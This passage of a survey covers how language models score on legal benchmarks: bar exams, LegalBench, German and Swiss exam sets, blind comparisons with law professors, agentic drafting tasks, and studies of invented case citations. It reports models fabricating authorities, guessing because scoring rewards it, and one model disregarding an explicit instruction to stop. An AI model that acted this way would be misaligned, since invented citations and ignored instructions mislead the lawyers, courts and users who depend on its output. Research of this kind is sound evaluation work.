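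OpenAI has long since replaced the model that produced these scores, but SARA remained in use. OpenAI used the dataset to demonstrate GPT-4's reasoning at its launch, as *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) recounts, and *LegalBench* (2023) included it in a larger collection of legal tests. Later researchers concentrated on the tax amounts, and some, as in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025), had language models work with formal versions of the rules.

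### GPT-4 and the bar exam

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, drew far more attention for its score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use in licensing lawyers. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two practical tasks, such as drafting a memorandum from a file of documents. Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito, who had earlier worked on predicting Supreme Court decisions, reported with two colleagues in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) that the model answered 75.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 68 per cent for the average candidate and about half for the model behind the first ChatGPT. Its written answers averaged 4.2 out of 6. Its total score was 297 out of 400, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. OpenAI reported a score of 298, which it placed at about the 90th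 percentile.

A percentile is the share of candidates who scored lower, so it depends on the comparison group. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), found that GPT-4's reported 90th percentile was consistent with figures from February sittings in Illinois. Most American law students graduate in spring and take the exam in July. February candidates, many of whom failed in July, score considerably lower. Martínez also estimated the same score's percentile in other groups.

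| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, written part |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who sat in a recent July | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The last row comes closest to comparing GPT-4 with practising lawyers, since people who fail the exam cannot normally practise. In this comparison, GPT-4 was average overall and weak on the written part, where candidates have to explain their conclusions. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how Katz's team had marked the written answers, so even the low written percentiles are uncertain. The dispute did not affect the main result, because a score of 297 or 298 is a pass regardless of how other candidates do.

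### Recall, reading and reasoning

To answer a legal question, a model has to know the rule or find it in the prompt, read the rule and the facts correctly, and draw the right conclusion. Accuracy does not measure these abilities separately. The American bar exam's multiple-choice questions do not supply the law, so a wrong answer may come from not knowing a rule or from misapplying one. SARA and COLIEE supply the law, but a model may have already seen it in training. Models could not have memorized the invented statutes, but these had no exceptions, dates or negation, which cause much of the difficulty in real statutes.

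Goebel and colleagues put COLIEE questions to ChatGPT without the relevant articles of law and found that it sometimes gave the right yes-or-no answer but supported it with irrelevant or false reasons. Some of its explanations nearly repeated the question, and others overlooked a phrase such as "except listed below". Kano later reported that newer models' supporting evidence was acceptable in most cases, but raised the possibility that their training text had contained something close to the answers.

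A second COLIEE task in 2026 required each program to find the relevant articles itself and name them along with its answer. Ngo and colleagues' system answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly, the best result in that task. It named every relevant article, but only about one in twenty of the articles it named was relevant. A rival system scored 90 per cent and named far fewer unnecessary articles. The first system ranks higher on correct answers alone, but a lawyer checking the answers would probably prefer the second.

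Legal knowledge and legal inference have proved difficult to measure separately, even with tests designed to do so. *JBE-QA* (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) used Japanese bar questions to measure legal knowledge, but commercial models did best with reasoning mode on, so the test evidently rewarded more than recall. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used separate questions for recalling a rule and for applying it. Lawyers already use this breakdown in teaching and practice, and it separates abilities that a single accuracy score would combine. The paper also notes that earlier benchmarks had consistently found models far more reliable at legal knowledge than at legal inference. Researchers can also grade each step of an answer, but *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts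 must write the marking schemes by hand, which makes this hard to do for large numbers of questions.

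## Legal question answering by reasoning models, 2024–2026

From 2024, developers trained reasoning models, which are language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. These models soon did so well on short legal tests that researchers could barely rank them and turned to exam essays, advice for students and whole professional documents. No answer key fully determines the grade for such work, so each result depends partly on the grader.

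Telling GPT-3, an ordinary language model, to reason step by step had mixed effects. Vaddi (2026), in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, found the same with nine newer and mostly small models. The instruction raised their average accuracy from 57.0 to 65.5 per cent when they had to decide whether a contract clause supported a statement, but lowered it from 53.7 to 37.7 per cent when they had to pick a court's ruling from five options. Part of that fall may come from the marking program, which counted the first valid answer in a reply. A model that discussed option A and then chose C could have been scored as choosing A.

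### A test of 162 short tasks

Forty lawyers and computer scientists published *LegalBench* in 2023. They gathered 162 tasks from 36 sources and sorted them largely by the steps American law students learn for analysing a problem: find the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and draw a conclusion. They added two categories, for interpreting documents and for understanding legal argument. Of the 20 models they tested, GPT-4 did best in every category.

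| Category | Tasks | Example | GPT-4 in 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting issues | 17 | Does a forum post raise a question about welfare benefits? | 82.9 |
| Recalling rules | 5 | What are the four requirements for a class action? | 59.2 |
| Reaching a conclusion | 12 | Does the Uniform Commercial Code govern the sale of a bicycle? | 89.9 |
| Applying a rule | The same 12 | The same question, with an explanation | 82.2 free of errors; 79.7 with real analysis |
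| Interpreting documents | 118 | Does a clause let one company audit the other? | 75.2 |
| Understanding argument | 10 | Does a sentence in a judgment define a term? | 79.4 |

A person with legal training marked each explanation by hand, once for correctness and once for completeness. An explanation that the code governs the bicycle sale "because the code governs goods" earned only the correctness mark, because it contains no error but leaves out the step that a bicycle is a good.

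Some models reached the right conclusion through partly wrong reasoning. American federal courts can hear a dispute between citizens of different states if it involves more than $75,000. In one task, Sophia, from Nebraska, sues Ava, from Washington, for $34,000. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the federal court could not hear the case because the sum was too small. But it also gave the false reason that the two women did not count as citizens of different states because they were "both from different states".

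GPT-4 averaged about 77 per cent on *LegalBench* in 2023, if its 162 tasks count equally. On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the testing company Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking with 88.6 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.5 and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.3. The best models therefore make about half as many mistakes as GPT-4 did, although the comparison is rough because Vals AI may weight the tasks differently. Most of that progress had come by March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 84.3, was released. At least 38 models now score between 84 and 89.

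The differences between the top-ranked models are too small to show which is better at legal work. Some of the remaining errors are probably faults in the answer key. Some of the tasks may also have been in the models' training data, since many were already online. The test is still useful for choosing a cheap model. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.3 at 15 per cent of the leader's price and answered in a quarter of the time.

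The benchmark tests only part of legal reasoning. Its contributors included only tasks with an objectively correct answer, which excluded questions on which reasonable lawyers may differ. They also kept the texts short because most models could read only a few pages when the project began. Each task tests one step separately, whereas a law exam requires students to apply all the steps to the same set of facts.

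### Exams with written answers

The LEXam benchmark contains 7,537 questions in English and German from 340 Swiss law exams, and some require free-text answers. A group of language models grades those answers, and the benchmark's developers checked the grades against human experts' judgments. Blanco (2026), in *Darwin-180B-RSI lidera benchmarks legales sin estudiar leyes*, reports scores of 62.7 for GPT-5 and 58.0 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both released in 2025. The highest score in October 2026 was 68.9, by a model that the Korean start-up VIDRAFT had made by combining existing models. VIDRAFT did no training on legal texts, though the existing models had presumably been trained on many.

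*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the case solutions that German law students write. A student states the rule to examine, defines its conditions, matches the facts to each definition and only then draws a conclusion. In the case of Ann's bicycle, just stating that she is guilty of theft would earn few marks. The student would have to explain what it means to treat a thing as an owner would, and show that selling the bicycle fits that definition.

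The benchmark has 581 published exam cases, 15 cases that the researchers wrote themselves, and 531 short questions on legal principles. For the cases, a language model compares each solution with an expert's and awards up to 100 points on ten criteria, such as finding the issues and matching the facts to the rule. The pass mark is 50 points, as in the German state exams. About 30 per cent of candidates fail the first stage of those exams. The table shows five of the 12 systems tested.

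| Model | Published cases: points | Published cases: passed | New cases: points | New cases: passed | Short questions: yes/no answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8 | 83% | 68.3 | 93% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 78% | 66.6 | 100% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.7 | 76% | 69.3 | 93% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5 | 50% | 58.9 | 73% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.1 | 45% | 56.1 | 67% | 73% |

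Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the short questions correctly as often as Claude Opus 4.7. But it passed only half of the published cases, while Opus passed three quarters, so knowing the principle was evidently not enough to write the solution.

The models may have seen the published cases and their solutions in training. They scored higher on the new, unpublished cases, but this is weak evidence that prior exposure did not inflate their scores, because there were only 15 new cases and they were easier than full state exam problems.

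Nagl and colleagues also gave people, most of them law students, two hours to solve each new case. Those who could use any AI system they liked did better than those who had only statutes, legal databases and the internet. The researchers did not record which systems people used or how, so the result cannot show how much of the improvement was the students' own work.

### Sixteen professors and forty questions

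Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) used no answer key or marking scheme in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. They invited all 60 professors who had taught contract law from a particular casebook in the previous four years, and 16 of them, from 14 American law schools, took part. Each professor submitted eight questions of the sort first-year students ask after class. The researchers chose 40 of these, ten in each of four categories: cases and codes, legal doctrine, hypothetical situations, and the policy behind the rules.

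In one hypothetical, A offers B an autographed poster for $20 but says B can accept only by having "Contracts Are Cool" written in the sky over their city. B telegraphs back, "I accept your offer." Gardner's contract program had to find the doubtful points in a whole exchange of telegrams, and it left them undecided. The models in this study received questions with the issue already identified and had to write an explanation suitable for a student.

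Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written, with instructions to spend no more than three minutes on each and to avoid research. Two Google systems answered all 40 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, worked without reference material. NotebookLM, which runs largely on the same model, could search the casebook. The researchers told both to act as a contracts professor and to write 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if the question needed it. They took those lengths from sample answers by the professors.

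In August 2025 the professors made 2,918 comparisons between two anonymous answers. Some comparisons paired a colleague's answer with a model's, and others paired answers from the two models. The professors chose the answer they would rather give a student, with no ties allowed, and could flag either answer as harmful to learning. No professor judged their own answers.

Gemini won 75.9 per cent of its comparisons with professors, and NotebookLM won 74.8 per cent. Individual professors won between 3 and 51 per cent of theirs. Each of the 16 judges chose the AI answers at least 56 per cent of the time.

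The competitors had not all faced the same opponents, so the researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from their matches. It assigns each player *m* a strength *ξₘ* and puts the chance that *m* beats *n* at 1/(1 + e^(*ξₙ* − *ξₘ*)). A player whose strength is about 1.1 higher than an opponent's is expected to win three times in four. Gemini came first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third.

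The study's closest measure to an error rate is how often judges flagged answers as harmful. On average, 3.5 per cent of the judges who saw an AI answer flagged it, compared with 12.1 per cent for a professor's answer. The rates for individual professors ran from 1.0 to 39.8 per cent, so at least one professor was flagged less often than either system. A flag does not necessarily mean that the answer misstated the law, because a correct answer can still confuse a beginner.

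### What the professors' choices measured

The result is strong evidence about quick answers to common questions but much weaker evidence about hard ones. The professors who wrote the questions marked 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer. They marked only ten as unclear, seven because a legal standard was vague and three because no clear rule or precedent existed. The models won about as often on these ten as on the rest, but the sample is small.

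The professors worked under a three-minute limit and were told to imagine a long line of students and an important meeting to get to, so the models beat office-hours answers rather than the professors' best work. Unfamiliar topics do not explain the result, because only 14 of the 153 answers came from professors who did not teach the subject or had to look something up, and excluding those answers made almost no difference.

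Longer answers tended to win, and none of the other six surface features measured, such as ease of reading and the number of references to legal sources, clearly raised an answer's chances. The models won more often than all seven features together predicted, which suggests that the judges also preferred the content. But the models had instructions to write at least 50 words, and a quarter of the professors' sample answers were shorter than that.

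Salinas and colleagues argue that the judges applied a shared professional standard. Judges who saw the same pair of answers agreed about 77 per cent of the time on policy questions and between 65 and 68 per cent on the other three kinds. But two judges who each picked the AI answer at random three times in four would agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), so agreement was well above chance only on the policy questions.

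The judges' preferences also cannot show that an answer was correct or that students would learn from it. In trials, a comparison took about 45 seconds, long enough to notice a muddled explanation but perhaps not to catch a misstated exception. The 16 volunteers came disproportionately from the most prestigious law schools. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, said in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that the team was "not advocating for wholesale adoption of AI tutors".

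To rank more systems, the researchers used another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, as the judge. On 754 pairs that the professors had already judged, it agreed with the majority as often as the professor who agreed with colleagues most. It then made 42,652 further comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 came first and ChatGPT 5.4 second, and every AI system ranked above the average professor. Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly better when it could reason before answering. NotebookLM and a commercial tutor, both with access to the casebook, did worse than the plain Gemini model they run on. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned first-year contract law and that long extracts distracted it.

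### Longer professional work

In 2025, Vals AI had lawyers and four AI products answer the same legal research questions, and law firms and academics graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products were more accurate overall, but lawyers did better on complex questions that involved several jurisdictions, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

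Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has since released a harder test. An AI agent receives a folder of documents and must produce finished legal work, such as a contract with tracked changes, using tools that read, search and edit files. It passes a task only if the work meets every item on a checklist written for that task. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the test in July, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6 per cent of the checklist items but passed only 14.2 per cent of the tasks. Thirteen of the 28 models passed no tasks.

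Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* reports results from November 2026 on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Gemini 4 Argon led, passing 27.1 per cent of tasks and meeting 96.3 per cent of checklist items. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.3 per cent of tasks and met 94.6 per cent of items. Claude Fable 5.2 passed only 5 per cent of tasks, although its predecessor had led the July run. A model's rank can depend heavily on how the test is run and scored, which differs between Vals AI and Harvey, so the comparison does not show that the newer Claude model is worse at law.

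The pass rate is lower than the share of checklist items met mostly because a task passes only if every item is met. If a task has 35 items and a model has a 96.3 per cent chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all 35 about 27 per cent of the time (0.963³⁵ ≈ 0.27). A longer checklist lowers the pass rate even if the quality of the work stays the same. Which figure matters depends on who uses the work. A draft that is 96 per cent complete can save a great deal of time for a partner who will check every page, but a client who signs it unread will not know whether it omits a heading or a limit on liability.

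In the current version of its test, Artificial Analysis scores any task zero if the model fabricates something material. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of such fabrication, about three per hundred tasks.

### People without a lawyer

Most of these tests give the model facts that a lawyer has already selected. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may leave out the fact that decides the case, bury it among irrelevant ones, or not realise that the problem is a legal one. *LegalBench* comes closest to this situation, with 16 tasks built from posts on a public legal forum. One post begins, "I am currently receiving support from social services, idk why", and asks why the agency wants a year of bank records. The model only has to say whether the post concerns public benefits, not what the writer should do.

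Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* has 262 questions on American immigration law, written by experts for seven kinds of user. In late October 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 75.4 per cent, well below the scores on short tasks. Vals AI also worked with the philanthropic investor NextLadder Ventures to test 23 models as a first source of help with civil legal problems. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), the models explained the law better than they directed users to local services, where they met only 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria. A tenant facing eviction next week may need the address of a free legal clinic more than an explanation of housing law.

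A model can also fail by answering before it has the facts it needs. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test of 19 models on 1,860 situations under Singapore law. The test measures, among other things, whether a model recognises that a fact is missing and asks for it before reaching a conclusion.

### How graders affect the scores

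Human graders disagree widely about legal writing. Nagl and colleagues cite a German experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18, with a pass mark of 4. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.5 points apart on average, and 42 per cent of marks were within a point of each answer's average. A model that scores two points more than another under a single grader may therefore not have written better answers.

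Graders are also influenced by who they think wrote a text. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students consistently rated versions of a legal document as more correct when they were labelled as written by a person. They also generally preferred a wordy version to a brief one, which fits the effect of length in the Stanford study. Hiding the author, as that study did, removes the bias toward human authors but not the preference for longer text.

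*SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, discusses an experiment in which practising lawyers judged answers to 30 professional tasks. The researchers had prompted a model to write the answers at three levels of quality. The lawyers recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly when they compared two answers at a time, but barely recovered it when they scored each answer against a checklist. This favours the Stanford method. However, the better answers in the experiment were better in every respect. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, which a checklist is designed to catch. A judge choosing between two fluent answers may not notice an issue that both missed.

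Language models now do much of the grading because lawyers are expensive. The main grader of the German cases was GPT-5.4-mini, which was also one of the 12 systems under test. To check it, Nagl and colleagues had people grade 45 solutions, with three blind reviews of each. The model's marks correlated at 0.76 with the human marks, and replacing it with any of five other models left the ranking much the same. Two of the six models agreed with the human graders well enough to replace one of them, but the researchers established this only for human-written solutions. It is less certain that a model can spot the faults in an AI's solution, which may read smoothly but skip the step of applying the rule to the facts.

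Checklists can be wrong as well. In preparing the latest version of its test, Harvey removed 17 items that no answer could have satisfied. A task counts as passed only when the work meets every item, so each of these had made its task impossible to pass. If they all came from different tasks, one task in seven had been impossible. Vals AI also found that the grading models could not read tracked changes in the files they were marking. Until it fixed this, a model could insert the right words in a contract and still lose the mark.

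## Invented authorities and unfaithful arguments

Graders may disagree about an essay's mark, but anyone with access to the law reports can check a citation. In 2023 a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing cases and quotations that ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers justify a claim by citing authority, so a false citation leaves it unjustified even if the claim is true.

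### How a model invents a case

American case citations follow a rigid pattern of party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A language model predicts likely text, so after training on many citations it can produce a well-formed one as easily as a grammatical sentence, but nothing in that process checks whether the case exists. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". A real decision begins on that page, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

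Famous decisions appear so often in training text that a model's most probable continuation is usually correct. Obscure decisions appear rarely, so the model may produce a plausible mixture of details instead. GPT-3 had the same trouble recalling statutes.

Developers also reward guessing. Demir (2026) recounts in *Commit or Abstain?* that Adam Kalai and colleagues blame scoring that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that scoring, a model that always guesses outscores one that sometimes admits it does not know.

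### Error rates and court filings

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *Large Legal Fictions*. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the American federal courts and asked four models 14 kinds of question about them, in more than 800,000 queries. Some questions were simple, such as which court had decided the case, while others asked for a quotation or whether one decision agreed with another. Where no database held the answer, as with a case's central holding, they asked the model twice and counted contradictions. Two contradictory answers cannot both be right, but a model can repeat the same mistake, so this method gives only a minimum error rate.

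On the questions with checkable answers, ChatGPT 4 gave false information 58 per cent of the time and Llama 2 88 per cent. The models did best when asked whether a case existed, partly because they tended to answer yes about any case. When asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed, they were wrong about half the time, no better than chance. They also often accepted false assumptions in a question.

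These rates describe recall of randomly chosen cases, most of which a lawyer would never need. Liu and colleagues ran a test closer to legal practice, giving eight generations of ChatGPT, from late 2023 to late 2025, the same 92 requests to draft legal documents. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted a citation as false if it led to no case or to a case with a different name. About 25 per cent were false for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23 per cent for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, but the rate rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less familiar ones, so readers had more citations to check and each took longer.

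False citations in court have multiplied. Demir reports that Damien Charlotin's public database listed 2,203 court matters involving them on 19 October 2026. Of these, 1,264 dated from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined. The count depends on how many people use AI and how carefully courts look, so the increase does not show that models have become less accurate. Many of the filers had no lawyer, but the database also includes judges' own orders, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes false citations in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026.

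### Real cases that do not support the claim

In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone cited a real authority for a claim it does not support. A defence lawyer in Pennsylvania, for example, cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* as requiring a plaintiff to show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. Liu and colleagues found that the case does not discuss that point, but searching for its name would not have revealed the error because the case exists.

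A source can also be genuine and relevant but too narrow to support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a federal rule for a 30-day deadline to appeal. The rule sets that deadline for ordinary civil cases, but a party has 60 days if the United States is on either side. Whether an authority supports a claim depends on the court, the date and the kind of proceeding as well as the wording.

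Liu and colleagues tested whether AI programs could catch such errors. They planted false citations in excerpts from appellate briefs written before 2022 and added 300 model-written statements of holdings. GPT-5, working as an agent with access to legal databases, found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, found only 62.8 per cent of the errors, but 76.1 per cent of its warnings were correct. GPT-5 found 83 per cent of the misrepresented holdings but only 53 per cent of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

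Some false alarms came from in effect treating an incomplete source as complete, the same mistake that had denied citizenship to the abandoned infant in the nationality program. The test included 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 65.9 per cent of them as false. GPT-5 labelled 25 per cent as false and confirmed 40 citations from other sources.

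A model may cite a source accurately without having used it to produce the answer, just as the statute had no measurable effect on BERT's answers to the tax questions. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), which tested models on court decisions and contracts, warns against treating legal citations as sufficient evidence of faithful reasoning.

### What retrieval repairs and what it leaves

Legal publishers offered retrieval as the remedy. A search engine finds documents related to the question, the program puts their text into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. If someone asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the program can look up the year. The program's links also lead to real documents, which largely solves the problem of invented cases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

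Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that promise with more than 200 preregistered questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The commercial tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42 per cent accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools. The third, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent of the questions, which left it fewer chances to make false statements. The researchers designed the questions to expose weaknesses, so the rates may be higher than in everyday use.

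In a trial run, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Thirty years of opinions apply that test, and most retrieval systems choose documents by how closely their text resembles the question, so an overruled opinion looks as relevant as a valid one unless the system also records how later courts treated it. The model may also follow the more common rule in its training text instead of a special rule in the retrieved document. There may be no document that answers a new question.

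In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined two search methods with four models and asked 317 questions about the European Union's data-protection law and a civil code in French. On the data-protection questions, the combination with the fewest unsupported claims used GPT-5, and 1.5 per cent of its claims lacked support. But its answers averaged about 18 claims, so one answer in five had at least one unsupported claim. With the other search method, GPT-5 made such a claim in 36 per cent of its answers. A small Llama model did so in nearly half.

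GPT-5's best result on the civil code, 8.3 per cent of answers, is doubtful. Das and colleagues also made a separate count of the answers that the evidence contradicted. That should be a smaller group, but it came to 16.6 per cent for the same system.

In a separate set of 142 questions written by legal experts, many errors came from questions built on a false assumption. People without lawyers are especially likely to ask such questions because they often rely on popular misconceptions about the law. Even if retrieval finds the right rule, the model still has to reject the false assumption.

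Giving models the text of the law reduced false references to statutes and precedents in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026). A law school graduate checked the references in the models' essays. With worked examples in the prompt, 30.8 per cent of those by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, were false. Adding the text of the law lowered this to 22.8 per cent. For Claude 3 Opus, the rate fell from 17.6 to 5.1 per cent.

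### Recognising that no authority fits

Lawyers sometimes search for a precedent that does not exist, and the useful answer is that there is none. Demir tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the test hides the court's note of its holding and offers five possible holdings. Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 passages, and added the option "none of these" to every passage.

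Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right holding 88.2 per cent of the time in the ordinary test, the best score among six language models. When none of the holdings was right, it picked one anyway in 37.8 per cent of the passages, compared with 81.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 85.6 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. All six models were fairly cheap, and Demir ran the four with adjustable reasoning, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai, at their lowest settings, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

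Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in only 30.1 per cent of passages with no correct holding, but it also answered "none" in 26.2 per cent of passages that had one. Accepting Gemini's answer only when another decision model agreed cut its wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of all passages, but raised the share of passages that a person had to review unnecessarily from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent.

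### Three-ply arguments from lists of factors

Kevin Ashley, who built HYPO, later helped test whether language models could produce its three-ply arguments. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a new trade-secret case and two precedents, one won by the plaintiff and one by the defendant. Each case was only a list of factors from CATO's set, so the models could not benefit from remembering real decisions.

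In a simple example, the defendant had agreed not to disclose the secret, but the agreement did not specify what was secret, and the plaintiff had waived confidentiality. The plaintiff cites a precedent in which a defendant who had made such an agreement lost. The defendant replies that the earlier defendant had also bribed an employee, and cites a case that a defendant won partly because the agreement was unspecific. The plaintiff answers that the factors listed for that case do not include a promise of secrecy.

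The test cases had about 12 factors each. Another model, GPT-4.1, listed the factors that each argument attributed to each case, and a program compared these with the case's real factors. In 30 more sets, the new case shared no factor with either precedent, and the models were instructed to say so and stop.

| Model | Invented factors per 100 supplied | Supplied factors used | Stopped when told to |
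|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4 | 85% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.6 | 78% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 8.6 | 73% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.6 | 69% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6 | 65% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 8.3 | 61% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.0 | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.1 | 42% | 0% |

The first two columns come from the cases in which an argument was possible. GPT-4o-mini invented little but left out more than half of what it was given. A reader checking its argument for false statements would find few and might not notice that it had omitted the fact that best distinguished the precedent. The two models trained for reasoning, QwQ and the DeepSeek model, invented the most. In one case, the DeepSeek model repeated the instruction to stop if the cases shared nothing, then named two factors as shared and continued.

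The published example of a case with no possible argument does leave room for one. The new plaintiff had taken security measures and the defendant had used invasive techniques, and both factors favor the plaintiff. In the precedent, the plaintiff won even though the only two factors favored the defendant. A lawyer could argue that the new plaintiff, with two factors in its favor and none against, should win as well, and Horty's result model would require that outcome. The test therefore measured how well models followed an explicit instruction more than how well they recognised a hopeless case.

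### Reasoning over a factor hierarchy

In a second test, the same group used CATO's method of deciding which differences between cases matter. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that sues a former employee. The company had taken no security measures and had waived confidentiality, but the employee knew that the information was confidential. In the precedent, a plaintiff that had taken no security measures lost.

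A difference between two cases is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it. Here the difference is the employee's knowledge, which helps the new plaintiff. In the hierarchy, it supports the claim that the employee had notice of confidentiality, which in turn supports a confidential relationship. The new plaintiff can emphasise the difference because the earlier plaintiff had nothing to support either claim. The defendant cannot downplay it because the earlier plaintiff had no other fact supporting the same point.

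The researchers generated 253 pairs of cases for each of three tasks. Each case had four factors, and a program applied the fixed rules to produce the answer key. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | List the differences | Judge one difference | Find every significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92.1 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 85.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 100 | 78.7 | 34.0 |
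| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 77.1 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 64.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 100 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

An answer to the last task counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right set, so a single error made the whole answer wrong. If a pair had four differences and GPT-5 judged each correctly 92.1 per cent of the time, it would get all four right about 72 per cent of the time (0.921⁴ ≈ 0.72). It scored 23 per cent, so this effect alone does not explain the drop unless the pairs generated for this task were harder.

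In one written trace that led to a wrong answer, gpt-oss-120b judged it significant that the two companies' products were identical, because it found nothing in the precedent that supported the same broader issue. It missed that the earlier defendant had used invasive techniques, which supports that issue by another route through the hierarchy. Like the pension networks of 1993, the models scored almost perfectly on a test that did not require the whole rule.

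The evidence for the title's claim about thinking longer is mixed. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 reasoning tokens (word fragments) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer for wrong answers than for right ones on both harder tasks. Hard problems also take longer and produce more mistakes, so the longer reasoning may not have caused the errors. Qwen3 did far better with reasoning than without it.

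Zhang and colleagues suspect that ordinary legal text hides this weakness because a model can adapt an analysis it has already read. Demir found that the strongest models could pick a case's holding from five options about three times in four when given only its citation. But removing names and citations from the full passages lowered scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so the models did not depend on recognising the case.

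The models in both factor tests date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Later results on other tests are mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra, as already noted, rarely fabricated anything material in professional legal tasks. But Thais and colleagues found that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored about 50 to 57 per cent on structured questions about human rights law. Among the questions with fixed answers, they did worst at detecting whether someone had violated an obligation.

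## Language models on open terms and contested cases

Rule-based programs stopped when they reached a term that no rule defined. The nationality program attached "good character" to its answer as an assumption, and Gardner's program kept both answers when its stored examples conflicted. A language model answers questions about such terms as readily as any other. Some judges have begun to consult those answers, and researchers have tested how consistent they are, whether they match what people think, and how a model decides a whole contested case.

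### Judges ask what words mean

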